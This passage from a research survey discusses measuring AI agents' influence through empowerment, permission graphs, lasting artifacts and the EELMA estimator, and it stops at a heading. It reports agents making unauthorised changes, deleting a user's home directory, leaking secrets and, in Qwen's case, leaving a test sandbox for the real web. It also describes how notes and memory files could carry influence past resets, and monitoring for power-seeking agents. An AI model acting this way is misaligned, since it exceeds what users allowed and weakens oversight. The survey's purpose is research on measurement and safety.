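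*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, describes a way to turn such a graph into a measure. It defines the scope of an action as the set of all resources that whoever takes the action can access through the graph. By design, the measure covers only the possible impact and leaves out how likely that impact is. The survey doesn't report the scope of any actual agent.

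An analyst needs both the tool's contract, which describes what the tool can do, and the account's permissions, which limit what the agent can do with it. Suppose a tool can cancel any of ten orders, but the agent's account has permission to change only three. The agent can then produce eight combinations of cancellations, so its empowerment over several messages is 3 bits instead of 10. Some tools, such as a login tool, also change permissions, so the analyst has to include permissions among the items that tools can produce.

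### What tools add to a model that only writes

Lin and Xu (2025) prove in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that tools give a model access to solutions it would have practically no chance of producing without them. A model without tools can still write a great deal, including a convincing description of a calculation it never ran.

The proof uses an idealised function that assigns a random string of m bits to every input and always gives the same answer for the same input. A model that can call the function gets the string at once. A model without it has to guess, and guesses correctly with probability 2⁻ᵐ. For any full solution y that contains the string,

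q(y) = p(y) · 2⁻ᵐ

where p is the probability with the tool and q the probability without it. With a 256-bit string, the text-only model's chance is smaller by a factor of about 10⁷⁷. Any reasonable minimum probability therefore includes the solution for one model and excludes it for the other.

This argument depends on the minimum probability. Without it, every string with a probability above zero would count, and the text-only model could also produce the solution by luck. Empowerment over transcripts would not show the difference for the same reason, since it was 830 bits for the order-handling agent whether or not its tools worked.

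Lin and Xu's second argument is that, for any limit on length, some problem is large enough that a program to solve it fits within the limit but the same work written out in prose doesn't. For example, a program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, while checking them one by one in prose takes a number of tokens proportional to how many numbers there are.

Lin and Xu tested the idea on 512 difficult mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, allowing 256 attempts at each problem. The version that could run Python solved 82.0 per cent, and the text-only version solved 68.4 per cent. Of the 512 problems, 15.4 per cent were solved only with Python and 1.8 per cent only without it. Lin and Xu label only the Python version as trained by reinforcement learning in this comparison, so some of the improvement may come from the training.

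In an appendix, they extend the argument informally to search engines, external memory and interactive environments. Their formula understates the difference for effects on the world. A text-only model might guess the right 256 bits, but it can't cancel order 3 by writing "order 3 is cancelled".

### Command lines, missing tools and wrong descriptions

Many agents have a general command line, a tool that runs any command on a computer. Suppose the five-tool agent also gets one with full access to the shop's database. It can now mark an order as refunded directly, without the manager's code. This tool's contract would have to list almost every item in the vocabulary as an effect, so the procedure would finish after one round. It follows from the definitions that the measure would then be trivial, because the count would depend on how many items the analyst had thought to list and would be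 the same for any two agents with that access.

The permission graph can still distinguish some of these agents. A command line inside a sealed container reaches only the files in that container, while one that runs under an administrator's account reaches the whole company's systems. But counting the systems an agent can reach shows little about what it can do to each of them. That depends on what arbitrary programs do, which no general procedure can determine for every program. Permission graphs can also be wrong. One drawn from the written description of Anthropic's security tests would have omitted the internet connection that a configuration error had left open.

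Agents can also find tools while they work, for example by searching an online directory or installing a package, but the closure covers only the tools on the analyst's list. Adding a tool never shrinks the closure, so an incomplete list gives a lower bound on what the agent can reach, provided the contracts are accurate and items never disappear. The bound may be far too low, because one new tool can make many of the listed tools usable. Babu and Iyer's benchmarks exclude open-ended tool discovery.

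The assumption that items never disappear causes errors in the other direction. Suppose the agent has one voucher to spend on either of two orders. The closure contains both discounts because each is possible, but the agent can never produce both. It has three possible outcomes instead of four, or 1.58 bits instead of 2. Money, stock and one-time codes are used up in the same way. Contracts that list only what each tool adds can't represent this, although an analyst could also list what each tool uses up and count the combinations directly.

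A contract can describe a tool accurately and still omit what happens after the call. In Gupta and colleagues' ServiceNow example, a contract based on the tool's reply would include the newly assigned equipment but not the lowered security clearance.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, measured how often tool calls break their contracts by checking them while agents ran. On a benchmark of real online services, their system rejected 29.4 per cent of attempted calls. In 17.6 per cent of attempted calls, the contract's requirements weren't met, often because the model had invented a value. The other 11.8 per cent ran but didn't return what the contract specified, and more than half of those returned empty results.

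### Skill, likelihood and weighting by success

A closure contains whatever some sequence of calls could achieve, even if the agent is unlikely to find that sequence. In the first of Babu and Iyer's benchmarks, models had to complete 102 office tasks with the same 100 tools in view. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, neither of them a current model, had identical reachable sets, but Haiku completed 48 per cent of the tasks and Sonnet completed all of them.

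Babu and Iyer then showed the models only the tool needed next, which left them far fewer possible actions at each step. Haiku's success rate rose to 94 per cent, and the average over four models rose from 83 to 99 per cent. A designer who tried to make an agent more capable by enlarging its reachable set could therefore make it worse at its job.

An obvious remedy is to give each outcome a weight equal to the agent's success rate at producing it. There is a precise way to do this, which follows from the definition of capacity and doesn't come from a published study of agents. Let m(s) be the highest probability with which any permitted action brings about outcome s. Then

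C ≤ log₂ Σ m(s), summed over all outcomes s

To see why, call the sum M and compare each action's outcomes with a fixed reference distribution that gives outcome s the probability m(s)/M. No action makes any outcome more than M times as likely as the reference does, so an action can convey at most log₂ M bits of information. If every reachable outcome is certain under some action, M is the number of reachable outcomes and the bound is exact.

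Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5.2, using their system, completed 90 per cent of financial-analysis tasks but only 35.5 per cent of navigation tasks. Taking these as realistic success rates, suppose an agent can try to cancel one order, succeeds at one of these rates, and otherwise leaves the order open.

| Success rate | Plain count | Weighted count | Actual capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
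| 90 per cent | 1 bit | 0.93 bits | 0.76 bits |
| 35.5 per cent | 1 bit | 0.44 bits | 0.21 bits |

Weighting outcomes by the agent's success rate separates skilled agents from unskilled ones and gives little credit for effects that a command line allows but the agent can't manage. Measured rates also reveal tools that don't work as described. But a success rate exists only for an outcome that somebody thought to request and check, so weighting doesn't help with undiscovered tools or the choice of vocabulary. A model that refuses to cancel orders also gets the same low rate as one that can't, although a different prompt might immediately change the first model's behaviour. The weights also measure only how reliably the agent produces an outcome, so they don't show whether the outcome matters to anyone.

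None of these studies of tool contracts and permission graphs tests whether reachability is a measure of influence. Babu and Iyer, Zhai and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues measure success on assigned tasks, and the two papers on permissions don't count anything. A direct test would give the same agent several sets of tools with closures of different sizes, ask it to make many different changes to a database, and check whether it can reliably make more of those changes when the closure is larger.

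## Episodes that reset and changes that last

An agent that changes a database has more influence if the changes last until the next day. Empowerment reflects this only if its horizon includes the next day. For language-model agents, the horizon is hard to express in hours, and what carries over from one run to the next depends on how people set up the agent and its tools.

### How the horizon changes the value

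With two messages instead of one, the order-handling agent can cancel none of the ten orders, any one of them, or any of the 45 pairs. This raises the number of reachable combinations of order statuses from 11 to 56.

| Messages | Reachable combinations | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 3.46 bits |
| 2 | 56 | 5.81 bits |
| 3 | 176 | 7.46 bits |
| 5 | 638 | 9.32 bits |
| 10 or more | 1,024 | 10 bits |

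The value stops rising at ten messages because the agent can then produce every combination. It is still informative at that horizon only because cancellations are permanent, so an agent with seven open orders has 7 bits and an agent with none has zero. If the shop added a tool for reopening orders, the agent could change any order's status from any starting point, and its empowerment would be the same in every state, whatever the horizon. The measure would then be as trivial as the 100-step calculation in the ten-by-ten maze.

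Nothing about the shop makes two messages a better horizon than ten. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) combines the values for several horizons, using a discount factor to set how much weight the longer ones get. For the order-handling agent, a weighted average over one to ten messages is 5.2 bits if each extra message halves the weight, and 7.8 bits if it reduces the weight by a tenth. The analyst therefore has to choose a discount factor instead of a horizon.

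In a maze, a short horizon can be a fair guide to a longer one. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment over only the next few steps, but found that cells with higher empowerment tended to be closer, on average, to all the other cells. This works when the same rules apply throughout the maze. Business software is less regular, and a single message can have effects that nobody notices for weeks.

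### Messages and time

In a simulated robot, each step lasts a fixed time, so a horizon counted in steps covers a known number of seconds. Choosing the horizon still takes judgement. Jung and colleagues warn that the horizon, the length of a step and the amount of noise depend on one another, and that researchers must choose them anew for each problem. In their experiments, they informally looked for the shortest horizon that produced the behaviour they wanted.

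A language-model agent's steps have no fixed length. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of these work periods lasted more than 45 minutes.

Some effects also arrive after the agent has stopped. Suppose the shop changes its tool so that cancellations take effect on the first of next month. The empowerment of one message is then zero if the analyst reads the order statuses that afternoon, and 3.46 bits if the analyst reads them next month. Sending nine more messages the same afternoon leaves the first figure at zero. The horizon must therefore specify both how many messages the agent may send and how long to wait before reading the outcome. The separate action and observation windows of Abel and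 colleagues can express both. An analyst could instead count the queue of pending cancellations as part of the state, which gives 3.46 bits immediately.

### What a reset removes

Researchers often test agents in environments that reset for each task. *Agent-Diff* (2026), for example, runs each task on business software in an isolated sandbox with its own initial state. If the shop restored its database after every ten-message episode, the agent's empowerment over order statuses would be 10 bits just before the reset and zero just after it. The agent could not affect the next episode, however long the analyst made the horizon.

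If notes survive, however, a 20-token note attached to an order can carry 332 bits from one episode to the next, provided the agent's first action in the next episode is to look that order up. Ten notes on ten orders can carry more than 3,300 bits. An agent that scores zero in a test environment may therefore score thousands of bits in the live shop with the same tools.

Resets can also be incomplete. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on undoing agents' changes, points out that a rollback must cover local and remote state and keep them consistent with the agent's context. Restoring the shop's database doesn't undo an e-mail already sent to a supplier. If the transcript survives the reset, the agent will have a record of cancelling orders that the reset has reopened.

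### Where an episode ends

Many agents keep notes for themselves. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), the agent's context resets between sessions, but it records events and general knowledge in a folder of text files that carries over to the next session. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes agents whose harness adds a memory file to the prompt at the start of every session. A background program also wakes each agent every 30 minutes to carry out tasks it has written down for itself.

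Such an agent may run 48 times a day, in sessions of any length, with a memory that lasts for years. An analyst could treat each run, each session, or the agent's whole lifetime as an episode. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues that alignment should concern the continuing system rather than a single run, because a mistake in stored information can affect later tasks. The argument is conceptual because Shkolnikov's experiments used a simulated bacterium rather than language-model agents with memory. Outsiders may not know which runs belong together. Anthropic, for example, says it cannot reliably group the separate requests it receives through its public interface into sessions.

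The calculation depends on whether the next session counts as part of the same agent. Suppose the order-handling agent gets a memory file and has one message left in its session. Twenty tokens are enough to list any combination of the ten orders. If the next session has ten messages and cancels whatever the file lists, that one message can lead to any of the 1,024 combinations of statuses, so empowerment is 10 bits. If the next session ignores the file and cancels nothing itself, empowerment is 3.46 bits. An analyst who treats the two sessions as one agent doesn't need to know how the second responds to the file, because its messages are then among the actions the agent chooses.

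It is also unclear whether the memory file belongs to the agent or to its environment. If it belongs to the environment, writing 20 tokens in it counts as 332 bits of influence. If it belongs to the agent, writing in it is like thinking and adds no influence until it changes what the agent does.

Lasting influence also doesn't have to be useful, and empowerment would count bad advice in an agent's memory as much as good advice. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that memories can become less helpful as an agent keeps rewriting them. In the clearest case, the agent got worse at the same problems it had used to build its memory.

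### Comparing an action with doing nothing

An analyst can avoid some of these problems by looking at persistent artifacts, the files, records and messages that remain after an episode ends. This requires a rule for deciding which changes are the agent's. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives one as part of a proposal for insuring agents' actions individually. A contract names the external components that matter, such as databases, payments or messages to other people. An action a has an effect if, for at least one named component X,

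P(X′ | s, do(a)) ≠ P(X′ | s, do(nothing))

Here s is the present state, X′ is the component's next value, and "do" means that someone sets the action rather than observing it. Chen also requires that the agent can't undo the change freely and immediately, within limits that the contract sets. The agent's reasoning doesn't count, because it changes none of the named components.

This comparison is closely related to empowerment. A channel with only two inputs, the action and doing nothing, has a capacity above zero exactly when the action has an effect in the sense of the formula, and that capacity can't exceed one bit. If the tools are deterministic, an analyst can compare every possible message with silence and count the distinct results. In the shop, the logarithm of that count is again 3.46 bits. In practice, analysts usually examine only the actions an agent took, so they don't learn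 what else it could have done.

A simpler method is to compare the state before an action with the state afterwards, but this can credit an agent with changes made by others. If a customer cancels order 7 while the agent is looking up order 3, the difference includes a cancellation that the agent didn't cause. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) showed in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that using such a comparison to discourage damage can lead an agent to interfere with what others do. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent lost reward for any permanent change from the starting state, even a customer eating a meal, so it took the dish off the conveyor belt before the customer could eat it.

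Comparing each action with doing nothing avoids this mistake, but a comparison made one step later misses delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, from which it falls two steps later. By then, the vase is on the belt whether or not the agent acted in its latest step, so the comparison doesn't link the breakage to any action. They fix this by following both versions of the world further into the future, with the agent doing nothing more in either. The same method would detect a cancellation scheduled for next month if the analyst followed both versions until then.

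Another choice is what counts as doing nothing. It could mean that the agent is inactive for one step, or that nobody ever deployed it. Suppose the agent cancels order 3 at a customer's request. If it had been inactive for one step, the order would still be open, so the effect is one cancellation. If the shop had never deployed it, a clerk would have cancelled the order that day, so by evening there is no effect. Chen's insurance charges are based on a third comparison, between the action and a cautious alternative, such as saving a draft instead of sending an e-mail. The contract fixes this alternative in advance, so the company running the agent can't choose one that makes the action look less risky. Empowerment doesn't need such a baseline, because it compares the agent's possible actions with one another.

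### How far changes reach

*GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) uses before-and-after differences to sort actions by "impact radius". The benchmark tests whether language models can predict how software responds to an action, and the researchers run the action to get the correct answer. They measured impact radius from these differences for 638 of the 1,632 test items.

| Level | What the action changed | Measured items |
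|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | 552 |
| L1 | One thing that the action names | 18 |
| L2 | Two or more things that the action names | 44 |
| L3 | At least one thing that the action doesn't name | 24 |

Of the items measured, 552 (87 per cent) changed nothing. The share among real agents' actions could be different, because Saban and colleagues designed the items as tests, many of which read a stored value or trigger an error. The benchmark also doesn't show how common wide-ranging effects are, because 953 of its 977 L3 labels were assigned by the program that built the item, without measuring any difference.

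Like tool contracts, the levels don't account for the wording of notes, so attaching any note to an order is L1. In Gupta and colleagues' ServiceNow example, assigning equipment to an employee would be L3, because it also lowers the employee's security clearance. But someone still has to decide what counts as one thing. A command that deletes the whole order database is L1 if the database counts as one thing, and L3 if each order does. The radius also doesn't reflect how many different actions are available, so an agent that can cancel only one particular order and an agent that can cancel any of a thousand both take L1 actions.

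It would take less work to ask a language model what an action would change than to run the action, but the benchmark results suggest that the answers would often be wrong. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 20 models that Saban and colleagues tested, predicted the complete result correctly for just under half of the items.

A list of changes doesn't show which ones the user wanted, so *Agent-Diff* fails any run that makes a change not listed in the task's requirements. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) separately checks whether an agent achieved its goal and whether the user had authorised each change. In this study, 11 models each attempted 201 tasks involving e-mail, calendars and support tickets. They made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent of all runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the goal. In about half of the runs with unauthorised changes, at least one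 of those changes was visible outside the user's workspace. The study doesn't estimate how much harm the changes would cause.

Real accidents give a better idea of how far changes can spread. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses the consequences of 207 publicly reported cases of coding agents misusing their access to files, including 158 confirmed incidents and 49 demonstrated attacks. Among the cases where the reports made the location of the harm clear, 42 per cent involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because an unquoted tilde stands for that directory on many systems.

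These cases come from bug reports, forums and social media, so they can't show how often such accidents happen. But an analyst who compared only the project's files before and after a run would miss a large share of the known harm. Even comparing every file on the computer could miss leaks of secrets such as passwords, which occurred in 17 per cent of the cases and can leave every file unchanged.

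Zhong and colleagues also built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. When they gave agents 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. With this file system, the agent's lasting influence on the files depends on what the user approves.

### Stored data and surviving code

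Even if persistent artifacts indicate influence, their size may not measure it well. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much data agents leave on disk. It compared eight agent frameworks using the same model, tools and document question-answering tasks. Five of the frameworks that saved data answered every question correctly, but the amount they kept ranged from 0.32 to 5.10 megabytes per task, a 15.7-fold difference. A sixth framework also answered every question correctly and kept no data.

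Most of the extra data were records of the agents' own work. Some frameworks save the whole conversation again after every step, and one of them stored the average piece of content almost 13 times. The repeats increase the byte count but not the mutual information, because thirteen copies of a message reveal no more about what the agent did than one. In tasks where the agent had to write a short file, the framework's own records took up to 24,033 times as much space as that file. Stored data can still matter later, since the framework that kept nothing couldn't resume an interrupted task, but how much it matters depends on what later reads it.

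Code offers a more natural test, because other people decide whether to keep it. Programmers propose changes to a shared project in a pull request, and the changes become part of the project when someone merges it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects until the end of 2025. It compared human code with code from supervised assistants, mainly GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex, and from Devin, which works more independently. The table gives the share of lines that somebody had changed or deleted by the end of 2025.

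| Author | Each pull request counts equally | Each line counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 34.5 per cent | 30.1 per cent |
| Supervised assistants | 24.1 per cent | 23.3 per cent |
| Devin | 38.0 per cent | 23.6 per cent |

Devin's code looks less durable than human code in the first column and more durable in the second. The largest pull request contributed 41.6 per cent of Devin's lines, so it strongly affects the second column.

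Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They found that 75.8 per cent of agents' lines of code survived, compared with 65.6 per cent of human lines, but the agents' lines were younger, so people had had less time to change them. When Xia and Miller compared lines within the same project and adjusted for age, the rate of change was 11 per cent higher for agents' lines, though the margin of error included a rate 15 per cent lower. The difference was clearer for bug fixes, which replaced agents' lines at a 51 per cent higher rate than human lines.

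Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, then tested how much such results depend on the method. They ran 88 versions of the analysis, varying, for example, how they followed a line through later edits and whether they compared code within or across projects. Supervised assistants' code usually lasted longer than human code. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of the 22 versions that compared code across projects showed that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. Lines in the same project often change together, and only three versions still showed this once the analysis allowed for that. No version that compared code within projects showed a difference for Devin.

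The evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that agents mostly write disposable code. It is weaker evidence about agents' influence, because whether code survives also depends on the people who maintain the project. Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed more changes, relative to human code, in projects that merged more pull requests without review.

### Attribution and reversibility

It is easiest to tell which changes an agent made in a sandbox where nothing else is running. Yu and colleagues gave every run a fresh workspace and home directory, because agents scatter data across working folders, databases and hidden files. In shared projects, it is harder to tell who made each change. Rahman and colleagues checked 325 pull requests that a public dataset credits to agents. They found that agents had made all the substantial changes in 67.1 per cent, agents and people had both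 made substantial changes in 21.8 per cent, and people had made all the substantial changes in 6.2 per cent. The history of the rest was unclear.

Even perfect records don't always determine how much influence each agent had. Suppose two agents at the shop are both asked to cancel order 3. The first cancels it at ten o'clock, and the second would have done so five minutes later. The first agent's action has no effect on the order's status at noon, because the second would have cancelled it anyway. The second agent has no effect either, because the order was already cancelled. Yet the order would still be open if neither had acted. As with the warehouse reminders, the definition gives no rule for dividing their joint influence.

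Empowerment also treats permanent and temporary changes alike. With all orders open, one message gives 3.46 bits of empowerment whether or not the shop can reopen cancelled orders. A measure of lasting influence should probably distinguish the two. The most obvious test is whether the agent can return to the original state, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that this treats breaking one vase and breaking a hundred as equally bad. They propose measuring the share of all states that an action makes unreachable. If cancellations are permanent, cancelling one order rules out half of the shop's 1,024 combinations of statuses, and cancelling two rules out three quarters. This measure reflects the size of the loss, but it again requires a list of states.

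Estimates of how often agents do something irreversible depend heavily on which actions people examine. Anthropic had Claude judge a sample of about a million tool calls, one at a time, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. In Zhong and colleagues' accident reports, at least some data was permanently lost in 40 per cent of the cases where the chance of recovery was known. The figures are compatible because the first covers ordinary use and the second covers mostly cases that had already gone wrong.

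Whether a change is reversible also depends on what else exists. Deleting a file is easy to undo if there is a backup and permanent if there isn't. Chen's limits on time and cost make the definition precise, but someone has to set them. If a file takes a week to rebuild, deleting it is reversible under a one-month limit but not under a one-day limit.

### Artifacts that nobody uses

Some artifacts last because nobody needs them. The warehouse staff ignore most possible notes, and an ignored note may stay in the database for years. Code can also last because nobody has a reason to change a line that no program runs, while a useful line may change within days because people are building on it. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat a change to a line as neutral, and found that improvements and new features accounted for slightly more changes to agents' code than bug fixes did.

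One way to identify unused artifacts is to extend the comparison with doing nothing, by removing an artifact and checking whether anything else changes. An analyst could delete a note in a copy of the shop's system and see whether the warehouse would pack or ship anything differently. For code, the analyst could remove some lines and run the project's tests, though this detects only the uses that the tests cover. The comparison is much harder when people use the artifact, because nobody can run the same week twice to find out what a supplier would have done without the agent's e-mail.

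## Estimating empowerment from agents' transcripts

Companies often keep records of what an agent did, even when nobody can compare its actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Song and colleagues argue that such records are enough to estimate the agent's influence. Their method, EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), estimates empowerment in bits from a collection of transcripts, without a list of states, a model of the environment or predefined tasks. Their paper, published at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, is the strongest case so far that empowerment is usable for language-model agents.

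EELMA began as safety research. Its first author, Jinyeop Song, writes on a project page, *EELMA* (2025), that there were no empirical methods for measuring power in language-model agents, and proposes EELMA as a way to monitor agents that might seek power. The conference paper presents it mainly as a way to evaluate capability with few resources. Ranking agents correctly is enough for comparing their capabilities, but monitoring requires correct scores for particular actions, including those of a skilled and determined agent.

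### Effective empowerment and the random future step

The term "effective empowerment" comes from Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They wanted to train an assistant that increases a person's influence over the environment. Channel capacity depends on how the world would respond to behaviour nobody has tried, and they had only samples of what the person actually did. They therefore dropped the maximisation and measured

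I(A; S⁺ | s)

where A is the action taken in state s, and S⁺ is the state K steps later. K is random, with

P(K = k) = (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹

The discount factor γ sets the measure's time horizon. Song and colleagues use γ = 0.9 to calculate maximum empowerment for the Tower of Hanoi. At that value, K is 1 with probability 0.1, 2 with probability 0.09, and 10 on average, so a single number covers both immediate and delayed effects.

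The random step also hides some influence, because the calculation leaves out how many steps have passed. Suppose button A makes a lamp alternate between red and green, starting with red, and button B does the same, starting with green. At any known step, the color shows which button was pressed, so an agent that presses each button half the time has one bit of influence. If K is random and γ is 0.9, the color provides only 0.002 bits of information about the button.

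In this formula, only the current action counts as the agent's choice. The agent's later actions follow its usual behaviour, so they count as part of the world's response.

### How EELMA works

Effective empowerment is an average over the steps in a record. For each step, one compares how likely the later state was given the action with how likely it was without knowing the action:

log₂ [ P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

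When the order-handling agent cancels an order in one message out of ten, each particular cancellation has a probability of 1 per cent before the message is known and is certain afterwards, which gives log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Cancelling nothing has a prior probability of 90 per cent, which gives 0.15 bits. Averaged over all messages, this is 0.80 bits, the same mutual information as before.

An analyst can count outcomes in the shop, but the same web page rarely appears twice in exactly the same form. EELMA therefore learns the ratio from text. A language model converts each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. A small trained network then reduces this list to 32 numbers.

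Two predictors are then trained to pick out the text that actually came later from a batch of 256 candidates. One gets the current text and the action as input, while the other gets only the current text. The training is contrastive, meaning that the predictors learn by comparing true matches with false ones. It uses a formula called InfoNCE to raise each predictor's score for the true match relative to the other candidates.

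After ideal training, the scores for a later observation o⁺ are

with the action: log P(o⁺ | o, a) − log P(o⁺) + c₁

without it: log P(o⁺ | o) − log P(o⁺) + c₂

Subtracting the second from the first removes log P(o⁺) and leaves the desired ratio, plus the unknown difference c₁ − c₂. EELMA averages the result over the transcripts. The subtraction comes from Myers and colleagues, who used it to reward an assistant. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated person scored 91 with their assistant and 69 with one that acted at random.

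Song and colleagues define empowerment over hidden states, but the formulas use observations, o. The difference doesn't matter in a game whose text lists the position of every piece. On a website, the text describes only the page the agent is looking at, so EELMA can't detect effects elsewhere unless they later appear on a page the agent visits. The embedding is also a coarse-graining, though nobody has specified it explicitly.

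Training the estimator took about four hours on one graphics processor and, on the website tests, added about 5 per cent to the cost of collecting the transcripts. Estimates stabilised with roughly half the data.

### Tests against known values

Song and colleagues checked EELMA's estimates in two games small enough for them to calculate the mutual information directly, by counting how often each action led to each later state. In Gridworld, the agent moves around a five-by-five grid containing four boxes that it can push. The other game is the four-disk Tower of Hanoi. EELMA's average estimates differed from the direct ones by 0.7 to 28 per cent.

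In another test, a language model estimated empowerment from its definition and the transition statistics. Its estimates were 10 to 25 times too high, but the prompt asked for scores from 0 to 10 instead of bits, so the size of that error doesn't mean much.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on how researchers train the embedding. In one Gridworld test, the typical error was 0.107 bits when the embedding model stayed fixed and 0.056 bits when it was lightly trained. Both errors are considerable, since the average value in Gridworld is only about 0.13 bits. Training more of the model made the procedure collapse. In a game, researchers can compare the estimates from each setting with the direct values and choose the most accurate setting.

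The paraphrase test checks whether EELMA can identify the same state when it is described in different words. A small language model rewrote every description, so an empty rod might be "barren" in one sentence and "unoccupied" in another. Direct counting fails if every description is unique, because each then appears with only one action and there is no variation to measure. In Gridworld, average empowerment calculated by direct counting fell from 0.134 to 0.011 bits, while EELMA's estimate from the paraphrases was 0.155 bits.

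The Tower of Hanoi results are contradictory. One table gives EELMA's root-mean-square error as 0.127 bits on paraphrases, lower than its 0.158 bits on the original format. But a separate comparison gives average estimates of 0.295 bits from direct counting on the original format and 0.025 bits from EELMA on the paraphrases, a difference of 0.27 bits. A root-mean-square error is never smaller than the average error, so these results can't both be right if they cover the same states with the same weights. Song and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that performance on this game "degrades substantially" with paraphrases. The evidence that EELMA is robust to wording is therefore good for Gridworld and doubtful for the Tower of Hanoi.

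Effective empowerment correlated with agents' discounted reward, a performance measure that gives less credit for reaching a goal slowly. Across changes to the models, prompts and memory, the correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The comparison used 15 models, with 1,600 Gridworld transcripts and 800 Tower of Hanoi transcripts for each setting. Letting an agent see its previous three steps raised its effective empowerment in Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger models had higher effective empowerment in the Qwen2.5 family, but not in the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families.

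Adding boxes or disks lowered both reward and effective empowerment. Song and colleagues also calculated the maximum effective empowerment with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. The gap between that maximum and the agent's own value indicates how much of the available influence the agent leaves unused. This comparison is probably the most informative use of the two quantities, but it is only possible in games small enough to calculate the maximum.

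### Websites and customer service

WebArena is a set of realistic test websites, including a code-hosting site (GitLab), a forum (Reddit), an online shop (Shopping) and the shop's control panel (Shopping Admin). Song and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3, and Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B. They report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between effective empowerment and discounted reward on GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin, and a flat relationship on Shopping.

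Each of these correlations uses at most four points, one per model, and may use only three. The published averages for the OpenAI models alone give correlations of 0.94, 0.86 and 0.83, which match the reported range exactly, so the calculation probably left out Qwen. The table below shows the results of the ordinary correlation formula for those three models. The last column uses the share of tasks completed instead of discounted reward.

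| Website | Correlation with discounted reward | Correlation with tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Reddit | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Shopping Admin | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Shopping | −0.11 | −0.99 |

With only three points, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities would show a correlation of at least 0.83 about 19 per cent of the time. The choice of performance measure also matters a great deal, because o3 completed the most tasks overall but often took more steps. On Reddit, o3 completed 18 of 105 tasks and GPT-4o 15 of 106, yet effective empowerment was 0.39 bits for o3 and 0.71 bits for GPT-4o. EELMA might be measuring efficiency here more than the ability to complete tasks.

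Some differences between models are also smaller than the differences between training runs of EELMA. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.035 bits higher than o3 on Reddit, but its three estimates ranged from 0.366 to 0.472 bits.

Pooling the four models and four websites gives 16 points with a rank correlation of 0.39, which compares only the order of the values. Song and colleagues also tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and those six points had a rank correlation of 0.71. In each case, a correlation at least that far from zero would arise by chance roughly one time in seven, even if the points were independent.

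EELMA still did better than simpler measures of variety. In WebArena, the best of five alternatives had a correlation of 0.16. In τ-bench, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its visits across states had a correlation of −0.71, because the more capable models made fewer distinct tool calls. Also in τ-bench, the share of visited states that were distinct had a correlation of 0.60, nearly as high as EELMA's.

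### When high scores didn't mean good performance

Song and colleagues report their failures, each with a different explanation. On Shopping, they suggest that reasoning was the bottleneck. An agent asked for the price range of a photo printer has to find the right pages and then compare the prices correctly. More influence over the pages doesn't help with the comparison.

On Reddit, Qwen did badly but had effective empowerment similar to that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the test environment and visited outside addresses. More than half of those visits went to the real Reddit website, about a fifth to blank pages, and most of the rest to Reddit's help site. The variety of places it reached raised its score. The score is therefore misleading here as a measure of skill at the task, but more useful for detecting agents that reach places they shouldn't.

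On τ-bench's airline tasks, larger models earned higher rewards and had higher scores, which rose from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. On the retail tasks, where the models passed only 3 to 7 per cent of the time, smaller models scored higher because their invalid calls produced varied error messages. The pooled correlation of 0.71 is therefore probably largely due to the airline tasks having both higher rewards and higher scores than the retail tasks.

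Song and colleagues conclude that the measure becomes less informative when all the models do very badly. A more specific explanation is that EELMA estimates influence from text. An invalid call leaves the retail database unchanged, but it does affect the error message the agent reads next. The retail scores may therefore be reasonable estimates of the observation-based quantity, but they are poor estimates of influence on the hidden state, which is the quantity in the definition.

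### The password study

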